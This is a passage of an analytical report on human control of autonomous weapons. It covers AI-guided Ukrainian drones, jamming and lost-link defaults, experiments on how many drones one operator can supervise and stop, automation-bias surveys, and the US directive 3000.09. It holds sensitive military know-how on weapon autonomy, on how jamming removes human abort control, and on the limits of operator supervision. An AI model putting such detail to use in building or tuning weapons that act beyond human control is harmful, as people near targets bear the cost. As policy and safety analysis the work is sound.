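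Physical evidence might not show who selected the target either, since a Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one used manually, as Zachary Kallenborn, a security analyst quoted in Rešlová's case, observed. To find out, investigators would need the video, the record of commands or the operator's testimony. After the F/A-18 shooting of 2003, investigators lacked the battalion's data recordings even though the battery belonged to their own side.

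If the Kargu-2 did hunt retreating fighters by itself, control after activation mattered far more than it does for the Harpy, which targets radars. Kallenborn noted that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar. A program that recognizes people could mistake the child for a soldier. The Kargu-2 could also encounter surrendering or wounded soldiers, since it can fly for half an hour within a potential search area of about 314 square kilometres.

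### Why jamming led to onboard guidance in Ukraine

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which stops the drone from receiving the pilot's commands.

Jamming works best near the target because radio signals weaken with distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from a target with a jammer beside it, and the pilot and jammer transmit with equal power. Halfway there, the drone receives the two signals equally strongly. Signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so with 500 metres to go, the jammer's signal is about 360 times as strong as the pilot's. Actual figures depend on antennas, power and terrain, but the jammer's advantage generally grows as the drone approaches. The drone also has to descend to attack, which may put hills, trees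 or buildings between it and the pilot.

A pilot who loses the link in the last few hundred metres usually loses the drone. The obvious remedy is to have a small onboard computer steer it over that distance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop drones that can do this, partly to get round jamming and partly to depend less on human operators. War Room (2025), an online journal of the US Army War College, describes how efforts to counter jamming led first to fibre-optic cables and then to onboard targeting.

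According to Trench Art, a military affairs newsletter, AI guidance spread widely among short-range FPV drones from 2025 and reached medium-range drones in 2026. Ukraine's special operations forces also use backup navigation on their best medium-range drones. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) reports that this backup takes over when weather, terrain or jamming interrupts the link, and that basic terrain-matching systems are being added to larger drones. Murdoch's *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (2026) reports that Russia's long-range Geran drones can navigate using stored images of the ground.

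Navigation of this kind does not make a drone an autonomous weapon. A drone that matches the landscape to a map to reach a power station is still attacking a target that a person chose, and so is a drone whose computer keeps it pointed at a truck the pilot has selected.

### A drone that follows a target and one that searches for its own

The best-documented system is TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. According to DroneXL (2026), the operator of an FPV drone fitted with the module finds a target and designates it from up to 1,000 metres away. The drone then locks on and completes the strike by itself, even if it loses contact with the operator. It can follow a vehicle moving at 80 km/h. DroneXL stresses that nobody has claimed the drone searches for targets on its own.

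Other accounts give shorter distances. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor says the module takes over for the last 500 metres. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper *Le Monde*, says it does so for the last 400 to 500 metres.

The difference between following a target and searching for one becomes less clear if the drone loses sight of its target. For example, a truck may drive behind a barn and two similar trucks come out on the other side. If the drone breaks off the attack, it has kept to the operator's choice. If it picks whichever truck better matches the stored image, it has made a small selection of its own, and if it searches the next village for a truck, the operator's choice no longer identifies the target. A limit on how far and how long the drone may look for a lost target would keep it from searching for a new one, but the limit would have to work without a link.

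How well the operator can choose also depends on distance. On a hypothetical camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, a truck 6 metres long would span about 13 pixels at 300 metres, 4 at one kilometre and 2 at two kilometres. A zoom lens would help, but an operator who has to judge from a few pixels will tend to rely on the computer's label, as the Patriot crews relied on the symbols on their screens.

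This is becoming more relevant because recognition software works from farther away. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions. The software can also identify some decoys and camouflage that fool people. In those cases the software may be right when the operator is wrong, which makes it harder to tell operators when to overrule it.

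CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers, officials and manufacturers, concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still made the decisions to engage. Some statements from Ukraine seem to contradict this. Bode and Watts cite a Ukrainian officer who said in 2022 that the country already carried out fully robotic operations without human intervention. The difference may partly reflect vocabulary, since CSIS found that the Ukrainian military used "autonomous" and "unmanned" interchangeably. In December 2024, for example, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

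Reports from 2026 mostly agree with CSIS. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article for a Norwegian engineering magazine, Valle (2026) wrote that pilots still flew the drones by hand until near the target. He thought full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable militarily. Small Wars Journal reports a one-off test of fully autonomous targeting, and notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit such targeting at the final stage. The drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed, and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that would need people only for the last step.

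Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 human involvement would be fully or partly removed from decisions about engaging targets. The drones described here have not gone that far, but they have removed a technical obstacle. A drone that can recognize a tank and steer into it mainly needs new software and permission before it can search for tanks by itself.

### Success rates and what they measure

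CSIS reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. These findings are consistent, since a success rate of 10–20% means an average of 5 to 10 drones per success, and a rate of 70–80% means fewer than 1.5.

These drones were still a small part of the war in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built. People could learn to operate unmanned systems with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That is a great advantage for an army short of soldiers, but half an hour leaves little time to learn when not to trust the machine, which the Patriot crews had not learned.

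RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten test launches with TFL-1 all hit their targets. This result is encouraging but does not prove near-perfect reliability. A system that hits 74% of the time would hit all ten targets in about one in 20 such tests, so the result is compatible with the range CSIS gives for combat.

Moving targets have been harder to hit. In 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* cited a Forbes report that manufacturers claimed an 80% hit rate but human pilots remained superior. Euromaidan Press also reported, in the war's fourth year, that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. The vehicle speed DroneXL gave in July 2026 suggests the technology has since improved, but that figure is a maker's specification, which is weaker evidence than combat results.

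None of these rates measures whether the target was the right one. A drone that hits a civilian van counts as a success if the pilot locked on to it. CSIS adds that forces expected strikes to land within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. That may be accurate enough for a trench, but not for a vehicle parked beside a house.

### What happens to abort and reporting when the link fails

Once a drone has locked on and lost its link, nobody can abort the attack. How much this matters depends largely on how long the drone still needs to reach its target. The table is based on a speed of 25 metres per second and a stationary target.

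| Distance at lock-on | Source of the distance | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | Shortest distance in RBC-Ukraine | 16 seconds |
| 500 m | Ukraine's Arms Monitor | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 m | DroneXL; average in combat in CSIS | 40 seconds |
| 2,000 m | Best conditions in CSIS | 80 seconds |

The operator in the earlier calculation needed 90 seconds to notice a problem and stop the weapon, and would have been too late in every row. An FPV pilot, who already has the target in view and is watching only one drone, might react in three or four seconds to a child running into the road. A working link would then be useful even in the last 16 seconds. But something is far less likely to change in 40 seconds than in the nine hours of a Harpy's flight.

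Doubling the lock-on distance doubles the time in which nobody can intervene, and also gives the operator a poorer view of the target when choosing it.

Jamming can block the abort command without blocking the video, because the drone's receiver is close to the jammer and the pilot's receiver is much farther away. The pilot may therefore still see the target but be unable to call off the attack. If a hill blocks the signal, the pilot is likely to lose both the video and the ability to abort.

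Links can also be intermittent. Euromaidan Press describes intercepted footage in which an FPV drone repeatedly lost its signal early in the flight. Later a menu showed that the drone was waiting for someone to confirm the target, and within seconds it locked on. In that design, the pilot needs a working link to choose the target but not to finish the attack.

Operators of some drones can still intervene after lock-on, as long as the link holds. The pilot of the Ukrainian LITAVR, which hunts other drones, presses a button to start the interception and can then still control its thrust or blow up the interceptor remotely. Self-destruction is the surest way to end a flight, but it is more dangerous over a town.

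When the link fails, operators also lose the report of the result. If a second drone is watching, they can learn what the first one hit. Otherwise they may know only that the video stopped, not whether the drone hit a tank, hit a bus or fell into a field.

### The case for a link and the case against it

The link that lets people confirm a target or call off a strike also creates vulnerabilities. An enemy can jam it, or trace its transmissions to the drone or the pilot and attack the pilot. An enemy that can imitate its commands can also take over the drone or order it to stop. Encryption makes imitation much harder, but it does not prevent jamming or hide a transmitter.

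The footage described by Euromaidan Press shows another weakness, because someone other than the pilot had captured the video. A force that uses a commercial network also depends on a service it does not own. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) concerns disruptions to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service.

An army under heavy jamming can keep people in control without giving up its attacks, as Ukraine's National Guard has shown with fibre-optic drones. These drones trail a thin cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or trace, and the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until impact. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in September 2026 that they made up 70% of the drones the National Guard used, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one part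 of Ukraine's forces, but fibre-optic drones are the best evidence against the conclusion some commanders would draw, that a weapon without a link is both safer from the enemy and more effective.

The drone has to carry the cable, which adds weight and limits its range, and the cable can snag or break. A cable also would not suit a munition that circles for nine hours or flies hundreds of kilometres. War Room reported in October 2025 that countermeasures were already in development.

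For longer flights, designers could build a munition that receives a stop command but sends no video. This would make it harder to find, because a drone has to transmit to send video, and transmitting can give its position away. A commander could still broadcast a coded order to deactivate the munition after a ceasefire, although the enemy could jam the signal. Without video, its users would not know what it was about to attack, so they could respond to changes in the wider situation but not to a school bus next to the target.

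### Continue, return, loiter or disarm

Every weapon with a link needs a rule for what to do when the link fails. The designers or the crew must set this rule in advance, because nobody can send the weapon instructions once the link is down. The power to intervene therefore never fully replaces advance limits, since control during an outage depends on this rule.

| Default on loss of link | Advantage | Cost |
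|---|---|---|
| Continue | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can abort, and if the drone is still searching, it selects targets unsupervised |
| Return | The user may recover the weapon and avoid an unwanted strike | Needs reserve fuel; may lead the enemy to the crew or bring a live warhead back to it |
| Loiter | Gives the link time to recover | Uses up fuel under enemy fire, and needs another rule for when the fuel runs low |
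| Disarm | Ends the danger of an unwanted engagement, if the mechanism works | Any jammer can defeat the weapon, and explosives may remain on the ground |

A drone that has to return can reach only half as far as one that does not, and can cover only a quarter of the area. If it can fly 40 km in total, for example, it has to turn back after 20 km. Many munitions could not land safely even if they returned.

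Disarming a drone has the same weaknesses as a mine's self-neutralization. A disarmed drone can still fall on someone, and the enemy may recover it. CSIS found that adversaries can copy hardware within weeks, although encryption protects the software for longer.

The documented Ukrainian guidance systems continue an attack without a signal once the operator has chosen a target. Before onboard guidance, a manually flown drone that lost its signal usually crashed, so jamming in effect aborted the attack and spared anyone near the target. Jamming a drone that has locked on to its target now prevents the pilot from stopping the attack but does not stop it. A defender who switches on a jammer after lock-on may therefore remove the pilot's last chance to notice civilians and call off the attack.

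A hypothetical example shows why the stage of the mission matters. Suppose the enemy jams 70 out of 100 drones just after lock-on, and that in one strike in 50 something happens in the final seconds that would lead the pilot to abort. If the 70 drones continue, one or two will carry out strikes the pilot would have aborted, and the other 68 or 69 will carry out strikes the pilot would have allowed. If they disarm, none of these strikes will happen.

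Now suppose that the 70 drones have not yet found targets and continue searching alone. If people would have stopped one strike in five, perhaps because the software had misidentified tractors as armoured vehicles, continuing leads to 14 bad strikes. The default is the same, but the result is about ten times worse. The enemy's jammer has also turned a supervised drone into an autonomous weapon, possibly without its users deciding to use one.

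This supports making a drone's default response to a lost link depend on the stage of the mission. A drone that has just locked on to a target its pilot examined could continue for the few remaining seconds, provided it breaks off if it loses sight of the target. A drone that is still searching could climb or back away to regain the link, loiter for a fixed time, and then return or disarm. The American directive makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons, which must not select new targets by themselves when communications fail.

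The objection is that an enemy who knows this rule will jam drones early, before they find a target, and so defeat them with little effort. This is a military disadvantage, and it will be greatest for the side with fewer soldiers and weaker jammers. It is smaller if the drone can switch to another frequency or use a cable, or if the crew picks the target before the drone enters the jammed area. Commanders might also let the drone keep searching over a stretch of sea or a minefield where they are confident there are no civilians, with a short time limit and a narrow target profile. They would then be using an autonomous weapon and would have to judge it as one before launch.

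A weapon that needs regular permission to continue, as suggested earlier for underwater vehicles, would stop even if the enemy jammed the order to stop. If a munition that can fly for nine hours needed permission every 30 minutes, an unwanted search would last at most half an hour after the last contact. The same requirement would be pointless for an FPV drone 20 seconds from impact.

Operators need to know what their weapon will do if the link fails, because that determines what they are committing to at launch. IAI's brochure for the Harop says the operator can supervise and abort an attack, but it does not state what the munition does if the link fails after the operator has authorized one.

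## Experiments on how many systems one person can supervise and stop

A working communications link is little help if the operator is busy with another weapon. Armies short of soldiers want one person to supervise many drones, and for more than twenty years researchers have tried to estimate how many machines one person can handle. Most of these studies measure how busy people are, how long machines wait for them or how often people follow a computer's advice, and very few measure whether anyone stops a wrong attack in time.

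### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

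fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot can run for 120 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of help. While it runs, the operator can help six others for 20 seconds each and get back to the first just in time, so the fan-out is seven.

This works only if the robots need help one after another. If all seven need it at once, the last waits 120 seconds before the operator looks at it, and the average wait is a minute. That delay would slow a robot searching a building, but a weapon that keeps operating while it waits could carry out an attack the operator should have stopped.

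Neglect time is also harder to define for a weapon. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot's progress at a given moment can be misleading, because the robot may be approaching its goal quickly while heading into a dead end. Similarly, a munition diving towards the wrong vehicle shows no drop in performance before it hits.

*Fan-out*, a 2004 conference paper by Olsen and Wood, divides interaction time into four parts: monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. They found that entering the command was a minor part of the total. A faster stop button would therefore save little time. They also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the operator has more robots to monitor and more situations to recall.

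Their first measurements of neglect time were too high. They had timed how long simulated robots kept making progress when left alone, but real users stepped in sooner because they expected a problem or did not trust the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) accounts for this with a new model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The new model predicts that the overestimate grows the more the operator misjudges the robot.

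*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's simulations, the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight per person. The paper found no such plateau in some other tasks, so eight is not a general limit.

### Waiting for an operator who hasn't noticed

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

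fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example above, an average wait of 20 seconds cuts the fan-out from seven to four, and a wait of 40 seconds cuts it to three. Cummings and Mitchell regarded even the corrected figure as an upper limit.

They tested the idea on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defence sites. Planners had assigned the targets beforehand, so the drones were not autonomous weapons, but the operators had to reroute them, check their timing and deal with surprises. Groups of three people each used a different display:

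- a table of times and targets;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline that also warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule;
- a timeline with a veto, where the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator intervened within 30 seconds.

Waiting time averaged 35 seconds while drones queued for an operator busy with another drone, 82 seconds while the operator worked out and sent a solution, and 264 seconds while the operator was free but had not noticed that a drone needed attention. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and others let one fly into a danger zone.

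When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, the estimated capacity fell by 36% with the veto display, which did best, and by up to 67% with the others. Only three people tested each display, so the exact percentages mean little. The finding that most waiting came from not noticing is more believable, since it held in both the easy and the hard sessions.

The veto version's good result also doesn't show that operators vetoed the right attacks. Cummings and Mitchell measured delays, and an operator who lets every attack through causes none.

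In a current system too, a low average workload can hide times when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on a person who helps robots out of trouble while they practise tasks with objects such as test tubes. In the most demanding task, a robot runs for 1,365 seconds and needs 42 seconds of help, so ten such robots would occupy the person for 31% of the time. According to the paper, such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times". If the robots run into trouble independently, about one alert in four will arrive while the person is already helping another robot.

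The overlap would probably be worse with weapons, because drones that share a faulty target profile or reach the same village together will tend to need the supervisor's attention at the same moment.

### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best-known field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns on Army training grounds. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, researchers on one team studied the two people who took turns as its "swarm commander". In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

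In these trials, printed tags on walls and boxes stood for enemy fighters, bombs and civilians, and the vehicles "neutralized" hostile tags over Bluetooth, so the trials did not test live lethal engagements.

The commander worked in a closed room with no view of the vehicles, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional map of the town. The commander started the team's prepared mission plan in phases and could then issue "tactics", such as surveying a building or going to a certain point. Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview with Adams, likens these tactics to the plays a quarterback calls. The commander could assign a tactic to particular vehicles or let the software choose them. The commander could also order a vehicle to stop or return to the launch area, nudge it when it was stuck, and use a side panel to end a tactic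 under way.

In the shifts that the researchers measured, one person reached a hundred vehicles only when some or all of them were simulated. On 16 November one commander had 91 physical vehicles, later joined by 30 simulated ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles during the shift. The next day the same commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, but all of them were simulated. On 18 November the team set out 140 physical vehicles, but two commanders shared the work.

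The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. Software used these signals to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds, and classed estimates of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of the 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) were classed as overload.

Overload was much more common when the commander was busy. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when important visitors were watching and almost everything launched at once, 16% of the estimates showed overload. Some peaks came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were stuck and which the "enemy" had neutralized. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, during technical failures the next day. An operator would most need to intervene in periods like these, so the 3% figure is little evidence of whether an operator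 could do so.

The measurements were also incomplete. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, although the commander's job was largely visual. The noise meter kept failing. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years, so their performance is a poor guide to what an ordinary soldier could do.

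### What went wrong when the commander needed to intervene

The vehicles communicated over a mobile phone network that needed a clear line of sight to its base station, and they regularly lost contact among the buildings. At one point the position reports were at least half a minute late. The team knew the map was wrong but kept assigning tasks.

The most telling episode came on 17 November, in the strongest gusts the team had experienced during a shift. The commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, and drones of one older type began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. Everybody knew what was wrong, and colleagues asked the commander, who was experienced, to recall the rest. The interface had a recall command but was receiving no position reports, and the commander could not issue commands until someone had fixed that. The first attempts to recall the drones came at 13:37, about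 six minutes after launch. An attack drone flying at 25 metres per second would have covered nine kilometres by then.

The commanders could direct a hundred vehicles because they left most choices to the software, and they could attend to little else when they had to make those choices themselves. This became a problem when the team mixed physical and simulated drones, because the software assigned both kinds to the same tasks. To protect the safety crew standing among the real drones, one commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand, and described feeling "red lined". Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles added to their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone.

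Checking a target is a choice of this kind. If 30 vehicles each found a target within the same five minutes and each check took 20 seconds, one person would need ten minutes to check them all. OFFSET shows that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but not that one person can judge what each vehicle is about to attack.

The commanders also worked with easier information than they would have in war, because the tags were designed for cameras to read. Adams and colleagues expect that software identifying real objects would make more mistakes and might increase the workload. Earlier in the programme, the team had tried live video from the vehicles, but it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor and bandwidth was limited. The commanders therefore supervised icons, much as the Patriot crews did.

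The commander also had colleagues who watched for hazards, changed batteries, ran the communications and passed on requests. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided its people into five roles. Its commander followed the mission without directly commanding the swarm, an operator issued the tactics, and a "health engineer" could command individual vehicles when the operator asked. A commander on that team who saw one drone misbehave might have to go through two other people to stop it.

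Adding a second commander does not necessarily reduce the workload for both. When the two commanders divided the town between them on 18 November, one reported a lower workload and the other a higher one, partly because the latter had to work out which of them had caused what happened near the boundary.

### Whether people override bad advice

An operator who notices a weapon's action in time to stop it must still judge that action to be wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a survey experiment to test how people respond to advice. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Sweden, China and Russia. Their task resembled that of the Patriot crews, and the paper cites shootings by those crews as examples of what can go wrong.

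1. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's, and had five practice rounds with feedback.
2. In each of ten further rounds they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft.
3. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The text described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Whether the advice was correct was random.
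4. They could keep their first answer or switch.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. That understates the adviser's influence, because people had no reason to switch when the advice agreed with them. If the advice contradicted the first answer in half of those rounds, and people switched only then, they switched in about 46% of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

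Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. With AI advice, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for those with a modest background, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. The peak is a concern for armies that train drone operators in half an hour, as Ukraine sometimes does, because such short training may leave operators with only a modest background.

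Other effects were small. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder images raised it by 3.5 points. Each practice round a person got right lowered switching by 1.1 points.

These rates combine switches after correct advice, which are good use of the adviser, with switches after incorrect advice, which show automation bias. The participants also had good reason to accept help, since on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than chance. The lower rate among people who knew most about AI could therefore mean that they caught more of its errors, or that they also rejected more good advice.

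Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. That may be true for recognizing a shape on a screen, but it's less convincing for a crew that has trained for months with one system, under officers who expect the crew to fire. Survey respondents also faced no risk that a mistake or delay would get someone killed or let a missile through.

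The order of events also differed. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first and had to find reasons to doubt it. If there is time, an interface could ask the operator for a judgement before it displays the computer's label. The experiment did not compare the two orders, so it is only a guess that this would help.

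### Which interface and training measures help

These experiments offer some indirect evidence about what might help, but none shows that a particular display or training course led people to stop more wrong attacks. The Army's 2006 tests of its reorganized Patriot crews came closer to showing this because observers watched for friendly fire, but the observers still saw it far too often.

Alerts can distract operators from more urgent tasks. In Cummings and Mitchell's study, operators whose display warned of busy periods ahead became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them at that moment. In the harder sessions, they lost significantly more time this way than operators with the veto display. The groups were tiny, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests reserving the most prominent alerts for weapons that are about to do something irreversible.

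Adams credits OFFSET's results partly to a display that hid unimportant information and to icons that summed up each vehicle's condition. One commander also said that tools added during the exercise made tactics easier to specify and the situation easier to understand. Both accounts are credible, but nobody ran the same missions with a worse display to test them. The icons also show only the software's estimate of a vehicle's condition, which can be wrong.

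A single command that stops a whole group can prevent wrong attacks that would occur while an operator stopped each machine in turn. Suppose the seven machines are drones with a shared fault, and each attacks a wrong target immediately and another every 45 seconds. An operator who needs 20 seconds to stop each drone will stop the last after 140 seconds, by which time the seven have made 16 wrong engagements. If the operator instead spends the first 20 seconds recognizing the fault and then stops all the drones together, they will have made seven. A group stop also interrupts any drones that are working properly, so operators will use it more readily if they can restart those drones quickly.

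There is even less evidence on training. Cummings and Mitchell gave all participants 90 to 120 minutes of training and required them to pass a test, so there was no untrained group for comparison. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people who did well in practice were a little less willing to change their answers, but they may have been better at the task from the start. A proper trial would include wrong targets in an exercise without warning the operators, sometimes several at once, and count how many attacks on those targets they stopped before impact and how many legitimate attacks they stopped.

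Until someone runs such trials, the safest way to decide how many weapons one person may supervise is to plan for the largest number of attacks that could begin at once. Suppose an operator has 30 seconds to veto an attack and needs 20 seconds to check it. If two attacks begin together, the second check would end after 40 seconds, when the weapon has already fired. If seven begin together, the operator could check only one in time, despite formally having the power to veto all seven.

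Having a weapon hold its fire until somebody has checked the target would avoid this. *Reverse to Advance* proposes similar scheduling for robots, in which one that needs help pauses until the person is free while the others carry on. A weapon that waited like this would no longer be autonomous for that engagement. If the operator were busy, it would miss opportunities, whereas a veto system would let unchecked strikes through. An enemy could also use decoys to keep the operator busy. That would be a serious weakness against incoming missiles, but a loitering munition with hours of fuel can usually wait.

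## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, does not require a person to check the target before an autonomous weapon fires. It requires that people be able to intervene in some autonomous weapons after activation, but not all. The directive is an internal Pentagon policy, so it binds the armed forces but not the CIA or private companies. The directive's rules became important outside the military in 2026, when AI companies and the government argued over whether the companies' models could direct weapons.

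### Which version applies

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) described the new text as nine pages longer, with ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on development. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's account called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". But the two texts differ in several ways that affect control after activation.

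The 2023 text was still the latest in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 requirements described here.

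### What the directive requires after activation

The directive requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the intended time and area, or else stop or consult an operator. When the communications link is down, the weapon has to apply this limit itself. The 2012 version mentioned only time. The US Department of Defense added area in 2023 but set no maximum for either. A munition that searches 300 square kilometres for nine hours complies with this rule if its commander intended it to do so. The directive doesn't require a cap on the number of engagements either, although a commander could set one as an "operational constraint" that the weapon must follow. A weapon can stay inside its area only if it can determine its position, which an enemy may prevent by jamming satellite navigation.

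The directive requires that operators receive "transparent feedback on system status". The 2023 text adds that the interface should make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. This addresses the kind of mistake behind the F/A-18 shooting of 2003, when an officer readied launchers without expecting them to fire. The directive does not specify how often a weapon must report, or for how long after launch.

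The interface must also provide "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating the system's functions. This is weaker than a duty to ensure that every weapon can still receive a stop command, because a clear procedure may work only until launch. The directive also sets no maximum delay for deactivation.

The directive is stricter about changes to what a type of weapon may attack. If the military changes an approved autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment so much that the original approval no longer covers it, senior officials must review the weapon again. Commanders in the field may not modify a semi-autonomous drone to hunt for its own targets unless they get the same approval or the new use is exempt. These rules do not determine who may widen the search area of a single munition in flight.

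Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon is out of contact, the correction can protect people only in later missions.

### When communications fail

The rule on lost communications mentioned earlier in connection with jammed drones comes from the 2012 version of the directive. In it, the US Department of Defense required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and engage new targets by itself if its communications degraded or failed. The 2023 version leaves out the sentence that set this requirement.

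The definitions still lead to much the same result. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If it loses its link, it may therefore finish attacking the truck its operator selected, or choose among the tanks of a formation selected as a group, but it may not search for other targets. A weapon with a fallback mode that searches for new targets whenever the link is down counts as autonomous and loses the exemption from senior review that applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

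But dropping the sentence did weaken the rule. The old wording specified what must not happen when the link failed. The new definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do, so it doesn't cover a drone that loses sight of its target truck and accidentally switches to a similar one. The directive covers such accidents only in general terms. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon minimizes the probability and consequences of failures.

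### Senior review and the exemptions for defence

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, whether the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, whether testing was realistic, and whether lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

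Several kinds of weapon are exempt, and for the most important autonomous ones the exemption depends on an operator's power to intervene.

| Weapon | Must an operator be able to stop an engagement? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Not required; an operator must select the target or group | No |
| Autonomous defence of bases and crewed ships, aircraft or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks | Yes | No |
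| Autonomous defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Yes | No |
| Autonomous jamming and other non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Not required | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Not required | Yes, twice |

A weapon counts as operator-supervised only if its design lets operators end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The directive treats jamming as a cause of failure, so a drone that can receive a stop command only over a radio link open to jamming arguably does not qualify, whereas a gun wired to a console on the same ship does. The definition does not specify how much damage is unacceptable or how many seconds operators may take to end an engagement.

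Defensive systems are exempt because they may have to fire before a person could approve the shot. In 2012 the exemption covered crewed ships and other platforms defended by weapons on board, and bases with people in them. The 2023 text extends it to networked defence, in which the launcher may be far from the base it protects. It also adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither sudden nor massed. This last addition is hard to justify by the need for speed, because when nobody is on board, waiting for approval puts a machine at risk rather than a crew.

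Exempt autonomous weapons may engage only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people as such, but equipment often has people inside it. The Tornado and the F/A-18 that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 would both have counted as materiel, and each battery had an operator at the console. The directive therefore exempts the kind of weapon with the clearest record of failed supervision from its most demanding review. Exempt weapons still need ordinary approval, testing and legal review.

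The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The directive does not cover mines, so its rule on time and area does not apply to the weapons that can remain active longest.

### Human judgement without the power to intervene

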